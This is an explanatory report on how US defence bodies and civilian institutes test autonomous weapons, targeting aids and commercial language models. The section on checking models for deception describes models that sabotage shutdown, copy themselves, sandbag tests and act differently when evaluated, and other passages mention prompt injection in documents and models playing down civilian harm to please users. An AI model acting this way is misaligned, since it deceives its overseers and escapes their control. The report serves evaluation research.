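There is no known public count of the weapons that officials have approved, refused or exempted by waiver. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson reportedly said that no weapon had yet been required to go through the review. CSIS reported in 2022 that no Pentagon organisation had tried to put one through it. In October 2023 a Pentagon official would not tell Vincent (2023) whether any system had been through the review since the revision that January. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), updated in March, notes that senior officials have not publicly confirmed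 whether the United States has developed lethal autonomous weapons.

CSIS took the lack of applications as evidence that the review was demanding. The services may instead have kept their weapons within the exemptions, or postponed the question by keeping a human in control. The record is not enough to tell which explanation is right, and it offers little evidence of how the review would handle a difficult weapon.

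Congress has increased its reporting requirements. The defence act for fiscal 2024 requires the secretary to notify the defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive. The act for fiscal 2025 requires an annual report on lethal autonomous weapons through 2029. According to DefenseScoop (2024), the report must list the systems that officials have approved, those that have received waivers and those under review, and the first report was due by the end of 2025. Part of the report may be classified, according to AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1066*. The fiscal 2026 act also requires the secretary to tell the committees of each waiver within 30 days and give the reason, the weapon and the expected duration, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*.

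The Senate Armed Services Committee wants to write the review itself into law in the fiscal 2027 act. Its draft, described in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026), would require that human operators be able to supervise a weapon and stop it. That would be difficult for a drone that fights without a radio link. The draft would also create a repository of failures and near misses, which could reveal faults that tests had missed. DOT&E would have to confirm that the weapons work in realistic conditions, though the Pentagon has proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds. The House version is less specific and leaves more to the Pentagon.

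### Software that recommends targets

Directive 3000.09 does not cover decision-support systems such as Maven because they are not weapons. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) also excludes "human decision aids that do not physically act". A targeting assistant built on a language model therefore falls outside both documents. DOT&E's manual excludes it too, because it is generative AI.

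The main argument for treating this software differently is that a human still decides. An officer who receives a recommendation can reject it, consult other intelligence or ask a lawyer, and remains responsible for the strike. By the same reasoning, the directive treats a weapon that finds and ranks targets as only semi-autonomous if an operator chooses among them. The US government has also argued that automated target identification could make strikes more accurate and reduce harm to civilians.

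Rosen and Anderson-Samways reply that the software influences the decision before the human makes it. Officers short of time may accept a recommendation because it fits what they already expect. A system may also learn to please its users, for example by playing down civilian harm when an accurate estimate would obstruct the mission. Over time, officers who rely on it may lose the skill to assess targets themselves. Rosen and Anderson-Samways base their claims about technical failures on experiments with advanced AI models, so they have shown that these problems are plausible in military systems but not how often they occur.

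The Patriot case supports the concern about time. A human crew fired at the Tornado, but they had a minute to decide, saw a misleading symbol and had no independent view of the sky. Human approval is a useful safeguard only if the person has the time and information to disagree.

Fakti.bg's *US, Russia soften global rules on AI weapons* cites a Washington Post report that the US military used Anthropic's AI against nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. Checking each target for an hour would have taken about 42 officers working around the clock. The military could staff that, so the number of targets alone does not prove that officers rushed their checks. Nobody outside the military knows how long they spent on each target.

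Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to extend the directive to decision-support software. They would make one named person accountable for each engagement, require operators to review every AI-generated target carefully at each stage, and keep records of how the system reached its recommendations. Simply adding the software to the semi-autonomous category would bring it under the directive's rules on testing and understandable displays, but would achieve less because semi-autonomous weapons do not go through the senior review.

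American diplomats have resisted a similar rule internationally. According to the Washington Post report, in early September 2026 US and Russian negotiators removed a clause from a draft UN text that would have required a person to check certain AI-identified targets before a strike. The removal weakens the case for relying on human review as a safeguard without a written rule, although the text was not binding and the change does not show that American forces skip such checks.

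For now, the Pentagon's broader guidance on responsible AI is a 2021 memo with six principles, including oversight and monitoring. GAO surveyed officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Some of the 10 identify targets or support tactical decisions. Four officials said their project's requirements did not match the principles, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The sample is small, and some projects were at an early stage. The office that helps staff apply the principles had filled only three of its 10 posts by February.

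### Testing AI agents in command and control

The Pentagon is moving from software that answers questions to AI agents, which pursue a goal through many steps and choose their own sources and tools. In June 2026 it launched Agent Network, whose agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options. The Pentagon promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight".

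Current testing methods may not be able to support that promise. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviews 240 documented testing practices and finds that they rest on eight assumptions, all of which are weaker for agents. For instance, testers usually assume that they can describe the range of situations well enough to test a representative sample, but an agent that picks its own sources keeps changing that range. Testers also assume that the system they tested is the one in service, but an agent with a memory changes as it works, even if nobody updates it.

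Errors can also accumulate over a long task. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and the steps are independent, it will complete a 20-step task without error only about 82% of the time. Several agents working together may produce faults that no test of a single agent would reveal.

Richard and colleagues conclude that testers cannot support a broad claim that such a system is safe, but could support narrower claims as methods improve. Testers might show that an agent works within a defined mission, that software blocks certain actions while the agent runs, and that the agent's results stay within a certain range between attempts. Because an agent changes in service, the researchers would also give test evidence an expiry date and make a named person responsible for the remaining uncertainty. Officials would then have to keep renewing the decision to field a system, whereas Directive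 3000.09 requires a new senior review only after a substantial change.

The researchers did not assess whether operators can supervise agents effectively, because that requires trials with people and their review included none. The Pentagon would need such trials to show that a commander choosing among an agent's options has enough time and information to reject them all.

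## How the Pentagon tests commercial AI models that it buys

The Pentagon buys the language models behind its new AI assistants from companies that sell much the same models to the public. It did not observe the models' training, and the developers may replace them within months. Since 2023 the Pentagon has become much more willing to use such models, but its means of testing them have developed more slowly.

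### From a cautious task force to a portal for everyone

In August 2023 the department set up Task Force Lima within the CDAO to find out where generative AI might be useful and what could go wrong. By November the department had identified more than 180 possible uses. But Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, said that most commercial language models were not yet mature enough to meet the department's ethical principles for AI, a requirement for operational use.

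The CDAO also invited people outside its staff to attack the models. In early 2024 it ran a public contest that paid participants for finding bias in an open-source chatbot. In a larger exercise on military medicine, with the non-profit Humane Intelligence, more than 200 clinicians and health analysts tested three popular language models on summarising clinical notes and giving medical advice as a chatbot. In January 2025 the CDAO announced that the participants had found more than 800 potential vulnerabilities and biases.

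The test was well designed in one respect, because the testers were the kind of people who would use the tools and could recognise a dangerous answer. But the announcement did not name the models or say how many of the 800 findings could have harmed a patient, so readers cannot tell from that number whether any of the three models was fit for a clinic.

By then the department had closed the task force and replaced it with a unit meant to field generative AI quickly. On 14 July 2025 CDAO (2025) announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million, to develop AI agents for national security work. Weeks later an official would not tell reporters whether the Pentagon had ordered anything under the contracts.

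GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's generative AI portal, opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. ChatGPT and Grok followed on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Anthropic's Claude is missing because of a dispute over limits on its military use. More than 1.7 million of the department's roughly 3 million personnel have used the portal, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Rolls Out Secure Commercial AI Capabilities on GenAI.Mil*. In *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026), the head of the CDAO said that the portal supported more than 100,000 custom AI agents. Tools from seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, were already running at the department's levels for classified work.

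In January 2026, Hegseth issued a strategy memo telling the Pentagon to accept that moving too slowly was riskier than using imperfectly aligned AI, meaning AI that does not reliably do what its users intend. The memo set a target of deploying the latest models within 30 days of their public release and listed testing and certification among the obstacles officials should remove. In June, a presidential memorandum called for national security agencies to deepen their partnerships with AI companies. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*, notes that it also told agencies to protect frontier models and data centres from foreign adversaries. Those protections address theft and sabotage, but models can also fail without being attacked.

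The case for speed is stronger for chatbots than for weapons, because staff who have no approved chatbot may use an unapproved one. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's first joint AI office, said in 2025 that people in the Pentagon were already doing so against the rules. An official tool at least keeps their documents on a protected system. This argument works for travel forms and meeting notes, but it gives little support for using the same models to choose targets.

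### Asking companies to forecast their own risks

The July 2025 contracts were not public until a lawsuit forced the release of more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to brief the Pentagon on how their models perform, advise it on its AI strategy and take part in simulated crises with its staff. In return, they could receive briefings on military missions, as well as test data based on the department's own uses.

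All four companies also agreed to supply "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises". A company's experts would predict what dangers its next models or features might bring, so that the Pentagon could prepare. The reason given in the contracts is that the companies have advanced forecasting skills and a clear view of what is coming next.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, calls the arrangement a conflict of interest. She told The Intercept that the companies have so far given little evidence for their forecasts and have favoured speculative dangers, such as an AI arms race, that make their products seem powerful. She also pointed to disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic that their models had broken into other companies' networks during tests, and questioned whether such firms were fit to design the safeguards.

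Part of this objection is hard to answer, because a company that wants a larger contract has a reason to leave out ordinary failures that would put a customer off. But only the developer knows what its next model can do, and the Pentagon would be worse off without that warning. The clause is a sensible source of early information but would be a poor substitute for a test. The rule against contractors running operational tests of their own weapons reflects the same distinction.

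Suppliers also know little about how the military uses their models. A reporter asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the company's tools had played a part in an American strike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren on the first day of the war. He said he did not know. Without that knowledge, a company can forecast what its model might do in general but not what it is likely to do in a particular targeting process.

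The Pentagon's contracts give it some means of checking the models it buys. An OpenAI amendment of 27 February 2026 includes a section headed "System Oversight", but the government redacted all of it. The released xAI and Google documents have no such section, though equivalent documents on their classified work had not yet appeared. New purchasing guidance, covered in MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring 'Unbiased' AI*, lets officials ask vendors about training, evaluations and safeguards. A vendor has 15 business days to answer a written notice that its model may have broken the terms on truthfulness and "ideological neutrality", which President Trump ordered for all federal language models. Officials could use the same procedure to enforce reliability in a military task, but the guidance doesn't set a standard for that. Congress is considering separate reporting duties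 for large AI suppliers, including those in a bill that Vincent (2026) describes in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*.

The Pentagon also appears to have wanted to change how the models behave. According to The Intercept (2026), one released document asked OpenAI for a version with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI replied that the document was an early draft, that it had rejected this language and that the signed contract does not contain it. The Pentagon also called the document a draft. However, The Intercept had requested only final contracts, and none of the papers it received were marked as drafts.

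A military customer has good reason to want fewer refusals, since a public chatbot may decline ordinary questions about explosives or enemy positions. Defense One's *Military AI needs guardrails*, by the former Pentagon cyber official Mieke Eoyang, argues for adapting these limits rather than removing them. A model that rarely refuses would also help the disgruntled service member in her example, who asks how to evade security and sell classified data. An evaluator would therefore have to measure refusals of legitimate military requests separately from refusals of insider abuse.

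### What the Pentagon checked before the tools went live

The CDAO would not say whether it had tested the models before it awarded the four contracts. DefenseScoop asked the office whether and how it had vetted them, and reported the answer in August 2025 in *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*. An official said the department would assess "both the opportunities and risks" during the prototyping work and mentioned "risk management practices", but gave no further details. This suggests that the Pentagon planned to do most of its assessment after the awards, separately for each use.

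That is a defensible plan for a prototype, because a model's risks depend on its use. Shanahan told DefenseScoop that experiments were fine but that operational use required real confidence in a model. He thought that confidence should come from both the companies' own test results and government tests. He also wanted to know whether the companies had handed over their model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. With the weights, testers can run a model on their own computers, study its internal workings and keep an unchanged copy to compare with later versions.

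Anthropic, the only one of the four companies to respond, said that it does not share its weights. It cited its rigorous safety testing, a certificate for its AI management and good scores on public rankings. The certificate covers how a company manages its AI work, not how well its models perform. Anthropic cited one ranking, MASK, as evidence that Claude seldom makes things up. But MASK measures whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, and its designers built it to separate honesty from accuracy. A model could score well and still give a commander a sincere but wrong answer.

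The published check on the models in GenAI.mil concerns data security. Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok are all cleared at Impact Level 5, the highest level for sensitive information that is not classified. Tucker's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) reports that ChatGPT was approved after months of security testing. ExecutiveGov's *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil* lists the three models' intended uses as planning, logistics, administration and market research.

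Documents typed into the portal should be safe from outsiders under Impact Level 5, but the rating does not measure how often the assistant will misread a supply table. The Pentagon has not published any measure of the models' accuracy on its own tasks from before the portal opened in December 2025. It may have such results, but users and outside researchers cannot see them. The department is also trying out AI agents to write some of the paperwork for its security approvals, according to Edwards. These would speed up the existing check without adding a test of accuracy.

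Khlaaf argues that, despite the portal's modest purpose, invented facts can pass from office work into intelligence and then into decisions that kill civilians. She gives no rate for such errors, so the size of the risk is unclear. But the route is plausible, because staff officers write many of the documents that commanders rely on.

She also points out that a company can change a model's behaviour without retraining it. In July 2025, the month of the awards, xAI changed the instructions that its Grok chatbot receives before each conversation, and Grok began to praise Adolf Hitler. Tests run on Grok the week before would not have predicted this. The Pentagon needs to know when a supplier changes such instructions and to repeat at least some of its tests each time.

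### A test system for any company's model

In March 2026 the Pentagon asked industry for a way to test commercial AI models quickly. Its Defense Innovation Unit, a Silicon Valley office that buys commercial technology, made the request jointly with the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’* (2026) reported that the programme is called MYSTIC DEPOT.

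An evaluation harness is software that runs different models on the same tasks in the same way. One part connects to the model, another runs the tasks, and others score the answers and write a report. The Pentagon wanted its harness to work with any vendor's model, to add new models automatically as they come out, and to run on networks with no outside connection. It also wanted a set of benchmarks for unclassified, secret and top secret work.

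The benchmarks had to resist gaming, so that a company could not raise its score by training on the questions. They also had to set baselines using open models, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW, ODNI Seek AI Evaluation Harness, Benchmark Proposals*. Open models make useful baselines because the government can keep an unchanged copy, so a sudden rise in that copy's score means the test has become easier.

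The most ambitious part of the request was for the harness to let experts compare humans alone, AI alone and humans working with AI, measuring workload and ease of use as well as results. According to the announcement, quoted by the defence journalist Peck, evaluators must find out whether human-AI teams "achieve better mission outcomes than either humans or AI alone".

Suppose evaluators want to know whether an assistant helps logistics officers write correct supply plans. Officers alone get 80% of plans right, and the evaluators would consider 90% a worthwhile improvement. To have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement at the usual 5% significance level, they would need about 200 plans each from officers alone, the AI alone and officers using the AI, or 600 in all. When a new model arrives, they can reuse the results for officers alone, and the AI can produce 200 plans in minutes.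 But officers must write another 200 plans with the new assistant, and that would be the slowest step if the department wants to adopt each model within 30 days.

The comparison could also show when human review improves the plans. If officers working with the AI did no better than the AI alone, their checks might still be valuable for legal reasons, but the Pentagon could not rely on them to catch errors.

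The harness would also simulate poor communications, which military planners call denied, degraded, intermittent or limited conditions. Ordinary benchmarks assume a steady connection and complete data. A tester could cut the link halfway through a task, delay some messages and drop others, then repeat the same disruption with another model. It matters in war that an agent waits or tells its user that its information is old, so an agent that fills the gaps with guesses would fail the test even if its final answer reads well.

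Automated red-teaming is the third main test in the request. Software would send the model large numbers of hostile prompts and known attack patterns, such as instructions hidden in a document that the model has to read. Unlike human attackers, the software can repeat this after every update at little cost. It mostly tries variations of known attacks, so it supplements skilled human red-teaming but does not replace it.

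Companies had less than two weeks, until 24 March, to respond. No award or test result had become public by early December 2026. The project has not necessarily lapsed, since the contract or its results may be secret. But the Pentagon's clearest public plan for testing commercial models is still a request for proposals, while the models are in daily use.

### The shortage of relevant benchmarks

A harness's usefulness depends on the tasks it runs, and few of the tasks that researchers have published resemble military work. CSIS's *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation* counted studies of language-model benchmarks in an online archive of research papers. The number rose from 54 in 2022 to 8,208 in 2025, but only about 2% concerned defence, and most of those dealt with cyberattacks or biosecurity. The search could not find secret or unpublished tests, so the count is better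 evidence about the research that outsiders can use than about all the tests the Pentagon has.

The CDAO has published guidelines for testing AI models, but CSIS says that they lack an active collection of benchmarks for military jobs. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* adds that the department has no standard, enforceable safety benchmarks. It would have the CDAO and the Defense Innovation Unit lead a shared centre for them. CSIS wants evaluators to treat a model like a junior staff officer and judge whether it understands what the commander intends and copes with ambiguity. It proposes four steps:

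- studies that compare the same task with and without AI
- realistic trials in war games and under degraded conditions
- common scoring rules for the military, laboratories and vendors
- a shared collection of benchmarks, kept up to date

CSIS had already built its own benchmark on foreign-policy crises, published in 2025. Its researchers wrote 400 scenarios about escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances, and used them to produce more than 60,000 questions and answers. They tested seven models released between April and September 2024. Gemini 1.5 Pro, Qwen2 72B and the smallest Llama 3.1 model recommended significantly more escalation than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. All seven also showed some bias between countries, often recommending less forceful action when advising China or Russia than when advising the United States or Britain.

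These differences matter to a buyer, because two assistants that both write fluent briefings could lead a staff to different decisions. But the benchmark has no correct answers. A cautious recommendation is wrong in some crises, so a low escalation score does not make a model a better adviser. The models tested are also more than two years old, and the companies have replaced them several times. The test would have to be rerun on the models now in GenAI.mil before its results applied to them.

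CSIS proposes to build the wider suite of benchmarks with partners, so it has an interest in finding a gap. But the Pentagon's request for MYSTIC DEPOT supports its finding, since officials asked for nearly the same things. A reasonable objection is that published military benchmarks would help companies train for the test and could reveal to an enemy what American planners ask of AI. A secret test set like the one in DOT&E's manual would solve this, and researchers could still publish the method and some sample tasks.

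### Whose standard of safety applies

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025), published by AI Now, argues that AI companies have taken over the vocabulary of safety engineering and weakened its meaning. In safety engineering, a safe system is one that does not harm people or its surroundings, and engineers show this by measuring its risk against a limit set beforehand. The Pentagon has such a standard, MIL-STD-882, which requires engineers to remove hazards where possible and defines how much remaining risk is acceptable. In the AI industry, according to the paper, "safety" has come to mean steering a model towards good behaviour, and terms such as "red-teaming" no longer imply a fixed limit on risk.

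Khlaaf and Myers West take nuclear power as their example. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the atomic bomb, proposed that a power plant should expose a person to a yearly risk of death of at most about one in 10,000, similar to the risks of everyday life. Starr thought that technical experts should calculate a risk and that elected bodies and regulators should decide whether to accept it. Khlaaf and Myers West object that AI companies now do both, and that talk of a race with China is used to excuse the lower standard. They think this could weaken the United States, because an enemy could exploit flaws in the AI.

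Such a limit is hard to apply to a general-purpose model. Engineers can estimate the chance of each known way a reactor can fail, but a chatbot may receive any question, and the harm of a wrong answer depends on who acts on it. By the 3/n rule, showing with 95% confidence that a model makes a serious error in fewer than one in 10,000 answers takes about 30,000 answers with no serious error. A team checking 1,000 answers a day would need all 30 days that the January strategy allows, and would have to repeat the test for the next model.

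Khlaaf and Myers West could reply that this is a reason to keep the models out of dangerous work. That reply is strong for targeting but much weaker for routine office work, where a person can check the output and a mistake does little harm. A limit that depended on the use would address most of their concern. The Pentagon would let a model draft a travel order after light testing, but would require far more evidence before the same model could suggest a target.

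CSIS would judge AI by how much it improves on people working alone. Khlaaf and Myers West reject human performance as a measure of safety in defence, because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. Suppose an assistant halves the ordinary mistakes in a plan but, once in 1,000 plans, marks a friendly unit as hostile. A comparison using 200 plans would show a clear benefit but have about an 82% chance of missing the second kind of error. Evaluators therefore need the comparison to decide whether a tool is useful, and a separate search for rare, severe failures to decide whether it is safe.

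### Checking models for deception

Both kinds of test rely on a model behaving in service as it did during testing. Pistillo and Stix (2025) question that assumption in *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security*. They write for Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, meaning that a model secretly pursues goals its users did not intend. In controlled experiments, models have sabotaged their own shutdown mechanisms and tried to copy themselves to other computers. A scheming model might also deliberately do badly in a test or secretly pass on confidential data.

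The Pentagon's existing principles require AI to be reliable, and also governable, meaning that people can switch it off when it misbehaves. Pistillo and Stix propose specific tests for both. To check reliability, evaluators would create situations in which a model could gain by lying, cheating on a task or disabling its supervision, and record how often it does so. To check governability, they would also attack the controls around the model to see whether it could get past them if it tried.

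These tests would fit into the process the military already has. Engineers would run them first during developmental testing, in an isolated setting. Operational testers would then repeat them under realistic conditions, beginning with unclassified information and low stakes and giving the model more access as it passed. A model that behaved suspiciously would go back to the engineers. Before testing began, the agency would state in the test plan what results it expected, so that nobody could lower the standard after seeing the score.

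Pistillo and Stix call this a background check and accept its main limitation, which is that no existing test can prove that a model is reliable, just as a clean record does not prove that a recruit is honest. Some models can also tell when they are being evaluated, and a deceptive one would have most reason to behave well then. Much of the evidence of scheming comes from experiments that deliberately gave a model a harmful goal, and in 2025 they thought that scheming in the models of the time might pose no imminent danger. Apollo also has an interest in promoting the type of test it specialises in. Even so, a failed test would be valuable because it would expose a model that no accuracy benchmark would flag.

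The conflict may also arise when an intelligence agency asks for something that breaks the rules the developer trained its model to follow, for instance on privacy. If the model openly refuses, the user is inconvenienced but knows about the conflict. A model that appears to comply while secretly doing something else is much more dangerous. Lowering the refusal rate removes the visible sign of conflict and does not test for this hidden behaviour.

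DOT&E's manual excludes generative AI, so it does not require anyone to include these tests in a plan. Pistillo and Stix suggest using contracts in the meantime. The July 2025 deals were for prototypes, and the Pentagon could make a production contract depend on passing agreed tests for deception and control. This would give the department leverage when the supplier most wants the sale. The government has redacted the items it later added to the four contracts, so outsiders cannot tell whether it has set such a condition.

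## Civilian institutes that test AI models with defence expertise

When the Pentagon tests a commercial model, it mainly wants to know whether the model suits its own staff. Finding out whether the same model could help someone build a nuclear weapon takes both weapons experts, who work in secret for the government, and experts on the model, who work for the company that made it. The United States and Britain have each set up a civilian institute to work with both groups. The institute deals with the companies and runs many of the tests, while defence and intelligence bodies supply specialists and classified knowledge.

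Putting a civilian body in charge of testing has some advantages. A company may be more willing to give an unreleased model to a measurement laboratory than to an intelligence agency that might want to use the model's hacking abilities. A civilian body can also publish its findings more easily. But because the testing is voluntary, both institutes depend on the goodwill of companies and ministers.

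### How the United States divided the work

President Joe Biden's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, issued on 24 October 2024, made the AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, the US government's main contact for AI companies. Companies would volunteer their models for testing before and after release. The institute would lead the unclassified tests, except on nuclear risks, and other agencies would run classified tests in their own fields.

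| Risk | Unclassified tests | Classified tests |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | AI Safety Institute | NSA |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Energy Department, mainly NNSA | Energy Department, mainly NNSA |
| Biological and chemical weapons | AI Safety Institute | To be planned by the institute, the Energy Department and the Department of Homeland Security |
| AI that causes harm by acting on its own | AI Safety Institute | No agency named |

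The institute had no responsibility for AI that the government wanted to use for national security, including the military's own AI. Any agency considering such a system remained responsible for evaluating it.

The memorandum gave the institute 180 days to try to test at least two frontier models before their release. It gave the NSA 120 days to develop a quick, classified way of measuring how much a model could speed up a cyberattack, and the NNSA the same time to do this for nuclear and radiological risks. The NNSA then had to finish its first evaluation of a model within 30 days of receiving it, testing the model as supplied and, where appropriate, after extra training that might bring out more dangerous abilities.

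Any agency that tested a model had to send the institute its results within 30 days, as far as secrecy rules allowed. If a model could seriously harm public safety, the institute would tell the developer and pass on the government's recommendations. The institute and the Energy Department each had to send the president an annual report that covered whether the test methods were good enough. This was useful because evaluators have little reason to volunteer the weaknesses of their own tests.

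For biological and chemical weapons, the planners also had to make sure that nobody mistook the tests for weapons development. A government that secretly tests whether AI can help design a pathogen may look to a rival as if it is designing one. Having a civilian body do the public part of the work probably reduces that suspicion, but cannot remove it while some tests are secret.

In November 2024 the institute set up a group to coordinate the work, the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists its first members:

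- the Defense Department, including the CDAO and the NSA
- the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories
- the Department of Homeland Security, including its cybersecurity agency
- the National Institutes of Health, the government's medical research agency

The institute chaired the taskforce. Its members agreed to develop new tests together and to run joint red-teaming exercises. The subjects of this work included conventional military capabilities and critical infrastructure as well as the risks in the table.

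### What remains of the arrangement

A new White House memorandum rescinded the 2024 memorandum in June 2026. The deadlines for the NSA and NNSA to develop their tests had fallen in February 2025, a month after Donald Trump replaced Biden. The new memorandum gives the NSA's director and the Director of National Intelligence, who coordinates the American intelligence agencies, 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI in national security. It does not mention CAISI. An executive order in the same month also made the NSA responsible for deciding which models have passed a threshold of hacking ability.

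Much of the civilian role continued, though on a different basis. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute in June 2025, he kept it in charge of unclassified evaluations and told it to work with the defence, energy and intelligence agencies, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. The taskforce also grew, and by May 2026 it had participants from more than 10 agencies, according to NIST. NIST still described it as active that month, a month before the president rescinded the memorandum behind it. CAISI continued to coordinate with other agencies afterwards, but the taskforce's status since June is unclear.

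No statute defines CAISI's duties. The arrangement depends on the commerce secretary's instructions and on other agencies' willingness to take part.

### How nuclear secrets became a usable test

The best-documented collaboration between a company and a defence body began before the memorandum, in April 2024, when NNSA started assessing whether Anthropic's Claude models could help someone make a nuclear weapon.

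Anthropic could not easily have done this alone. To judge whether an answer about bomb design is dangerous, a tester has to know which details matter, and the government keeps many of those details secret. The US Atomic Energy Act is another obstacle, because it can apply to weapon information that a private person works out independently. Princeton CITP's *AI “Born Secret”?* describes the case of John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who designed a nuclear weapon on paper in 1976 using only public sources. The government classified his work and made it illegal to distribute. A company that got its own model to produce a good design during testing might therefore be unable to share it lawfully.

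NNSA staff spent a year red-teaming Claude in a secure environment to measure the risk, then worked with Anthropic to build a defence against it. The defence is a classifier, a separate AI system that labels conversations about nuclear technology as worrying or harmless, much as a spam filter sorts email. Anthropic described the process in August 2025.

NNSA used what it learned from the red-teaming to list warning signs that separate questions about nuclear weapons from questions about nuclear power, medicine or policy. It kept the list's secrecy level low enough to share with Anthropic, whose staff used it to build the classifier. To do so, NNSA probably left out some of the most sensitive signs, which would make the classifier weaker against questions that touch on the most closely guarded secrets.

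The two sides then tested the classifier on invented conversations, to avoid exposing NNSA's secrets or the conversations of Anthropic's users. NNSA supplied example prompts, and Anthropic generated more from them, over 300 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier, and NNSA checked whether the classifier's labels were right. Anthropic adjusted the classifier in response and repeated the process.

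In this preliminary test the classifier caught 94.8% of the dangerous prompts and raised no false alarms on the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. Since its only mistakes were dangerous prompts that it missed, these figures imply that about 73% of the prompts were dangerous, or roughly 220 out of 300.

Eighty harmless prompts are too few to establish a low rate of false alarms. Even if none of the 80 is flagged, the 3/n rule gives 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 4%. The rate needs to be low because nearly all real conversations about nuclear topics are innocent. If 100 out of a million such conversations were dangerous, the classifier would catch about 95 of them. A false alarm rate of 1% would also flag about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in 100 would be correct.

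Anthropic also did not say whether the published figures came from new prompts or from prompts it had already used to improve the classifier. If it reused them, the figures would overstate the classifier's performance. DOT&E's manual avoids this problem by having testers withhold one set of data from the developer.

Anthropic later ran the classifier on a percentage of real conversations with Claude. It said that the classifier performed well but gave no error rates. The classifier caught prompts from Anthropic's own red-teamers, who did not know that it was running. It also wrongly flagged some discussions of news from the Middle East. Another system, which summarises many flagged conversations together, then correctly identified these as harmless. A second check like this is probably essential if most of the flags are false.

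Heidy Khlaaf doubts that the project addresses a real danger and has called Anthropic's promise "security theater", according to the AI Now Institute. She thinks a language model is limited by its training data, so the classifier is unnecessary if Claude was never trained on nuclear secrets.

Phillips's design is a partial answer, since he used only public information. A model that had never seen a secret document could still help by collecting and explaining scattered facts. But designing a weapon on paper is much easier than obtaining the nuclear material and building one, and neither NNSA nor Anthropic has published how much help Claude gave the red-teamers. The published evidence shows that the classifier recognises worrying conversations fairly well, but only the unpublished results could settle Khlaaf's question of whether those conversations would bring anyone closer to a bomb.

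Anthropic planned to share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, so that others could build similar classifiers with NNSA. This uses scarce specialists efficiently, because one list of warning signs could serve many companies. Adoption is voluntary, however, and a company that releases its model for anyone to download cannot make users keep the classifier on.

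### What CAISI has tested

CAISI does similar work for a wider range of risks. By 5 May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. That day it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the number of developers it works with to five. OpenAI and Anthropic had worked with it since the Biden administration.

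Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with weaker safeguards or none. A public model may refuse to write malicious code, so testing it would mostly measure its refusals. An attacker might get around those refusals, or a thief who stole the model might remove them. Testing the weakened version shows what the model can do without them. The results overstate the danger from ordinary users, so a full assessment also needs separate tests of how well the safeguards hold.

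The agreements allow testing in classified settings, and specialists from other agencies can take part through the taskforce. NIST did not say how many of the 40 evaluations used secret material. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* reported on 11 May that the Commerce Department had removed the announcement.

One of the last evaluations CAISI published covered DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model that anyone can download. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* combined the results of a set of benchmarks into one score and compared it with the scores of leading American models over time. CAISI concluded that DeepSeek's model was about eight months behind.

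The hacking part of the evaluation used 285 "capture the flag" challenges, in which a model must break into a deliberately flawed program and retrieve hidden text. DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 32% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved 46%, according to Doolpa's *NIST CAISI Evaluation Lands* (2026). If CAISI had run every challenge on both models, chance alone would very rarely produce a gap that large. But it ran DeepSeek's model on only some of the challenges and estimated the rest, so the comparison is less certain.

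Some programmers dismissed the evaluation as a "hit piece", partly because CAISI had used private benchmarks. Keeping the questions private is a sensible precaution, like the secret data in DOT&E's manual, but outsiders cannot check whether they are fair. CAISI's findings on cost are some evidence against bias. NIST's 2025 report *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* placed DeepSeek behind American models on both cost and performance, but in 2026 CAISI found the new model up to 53% cheaper on some measures and up to 41% more expensive on others.

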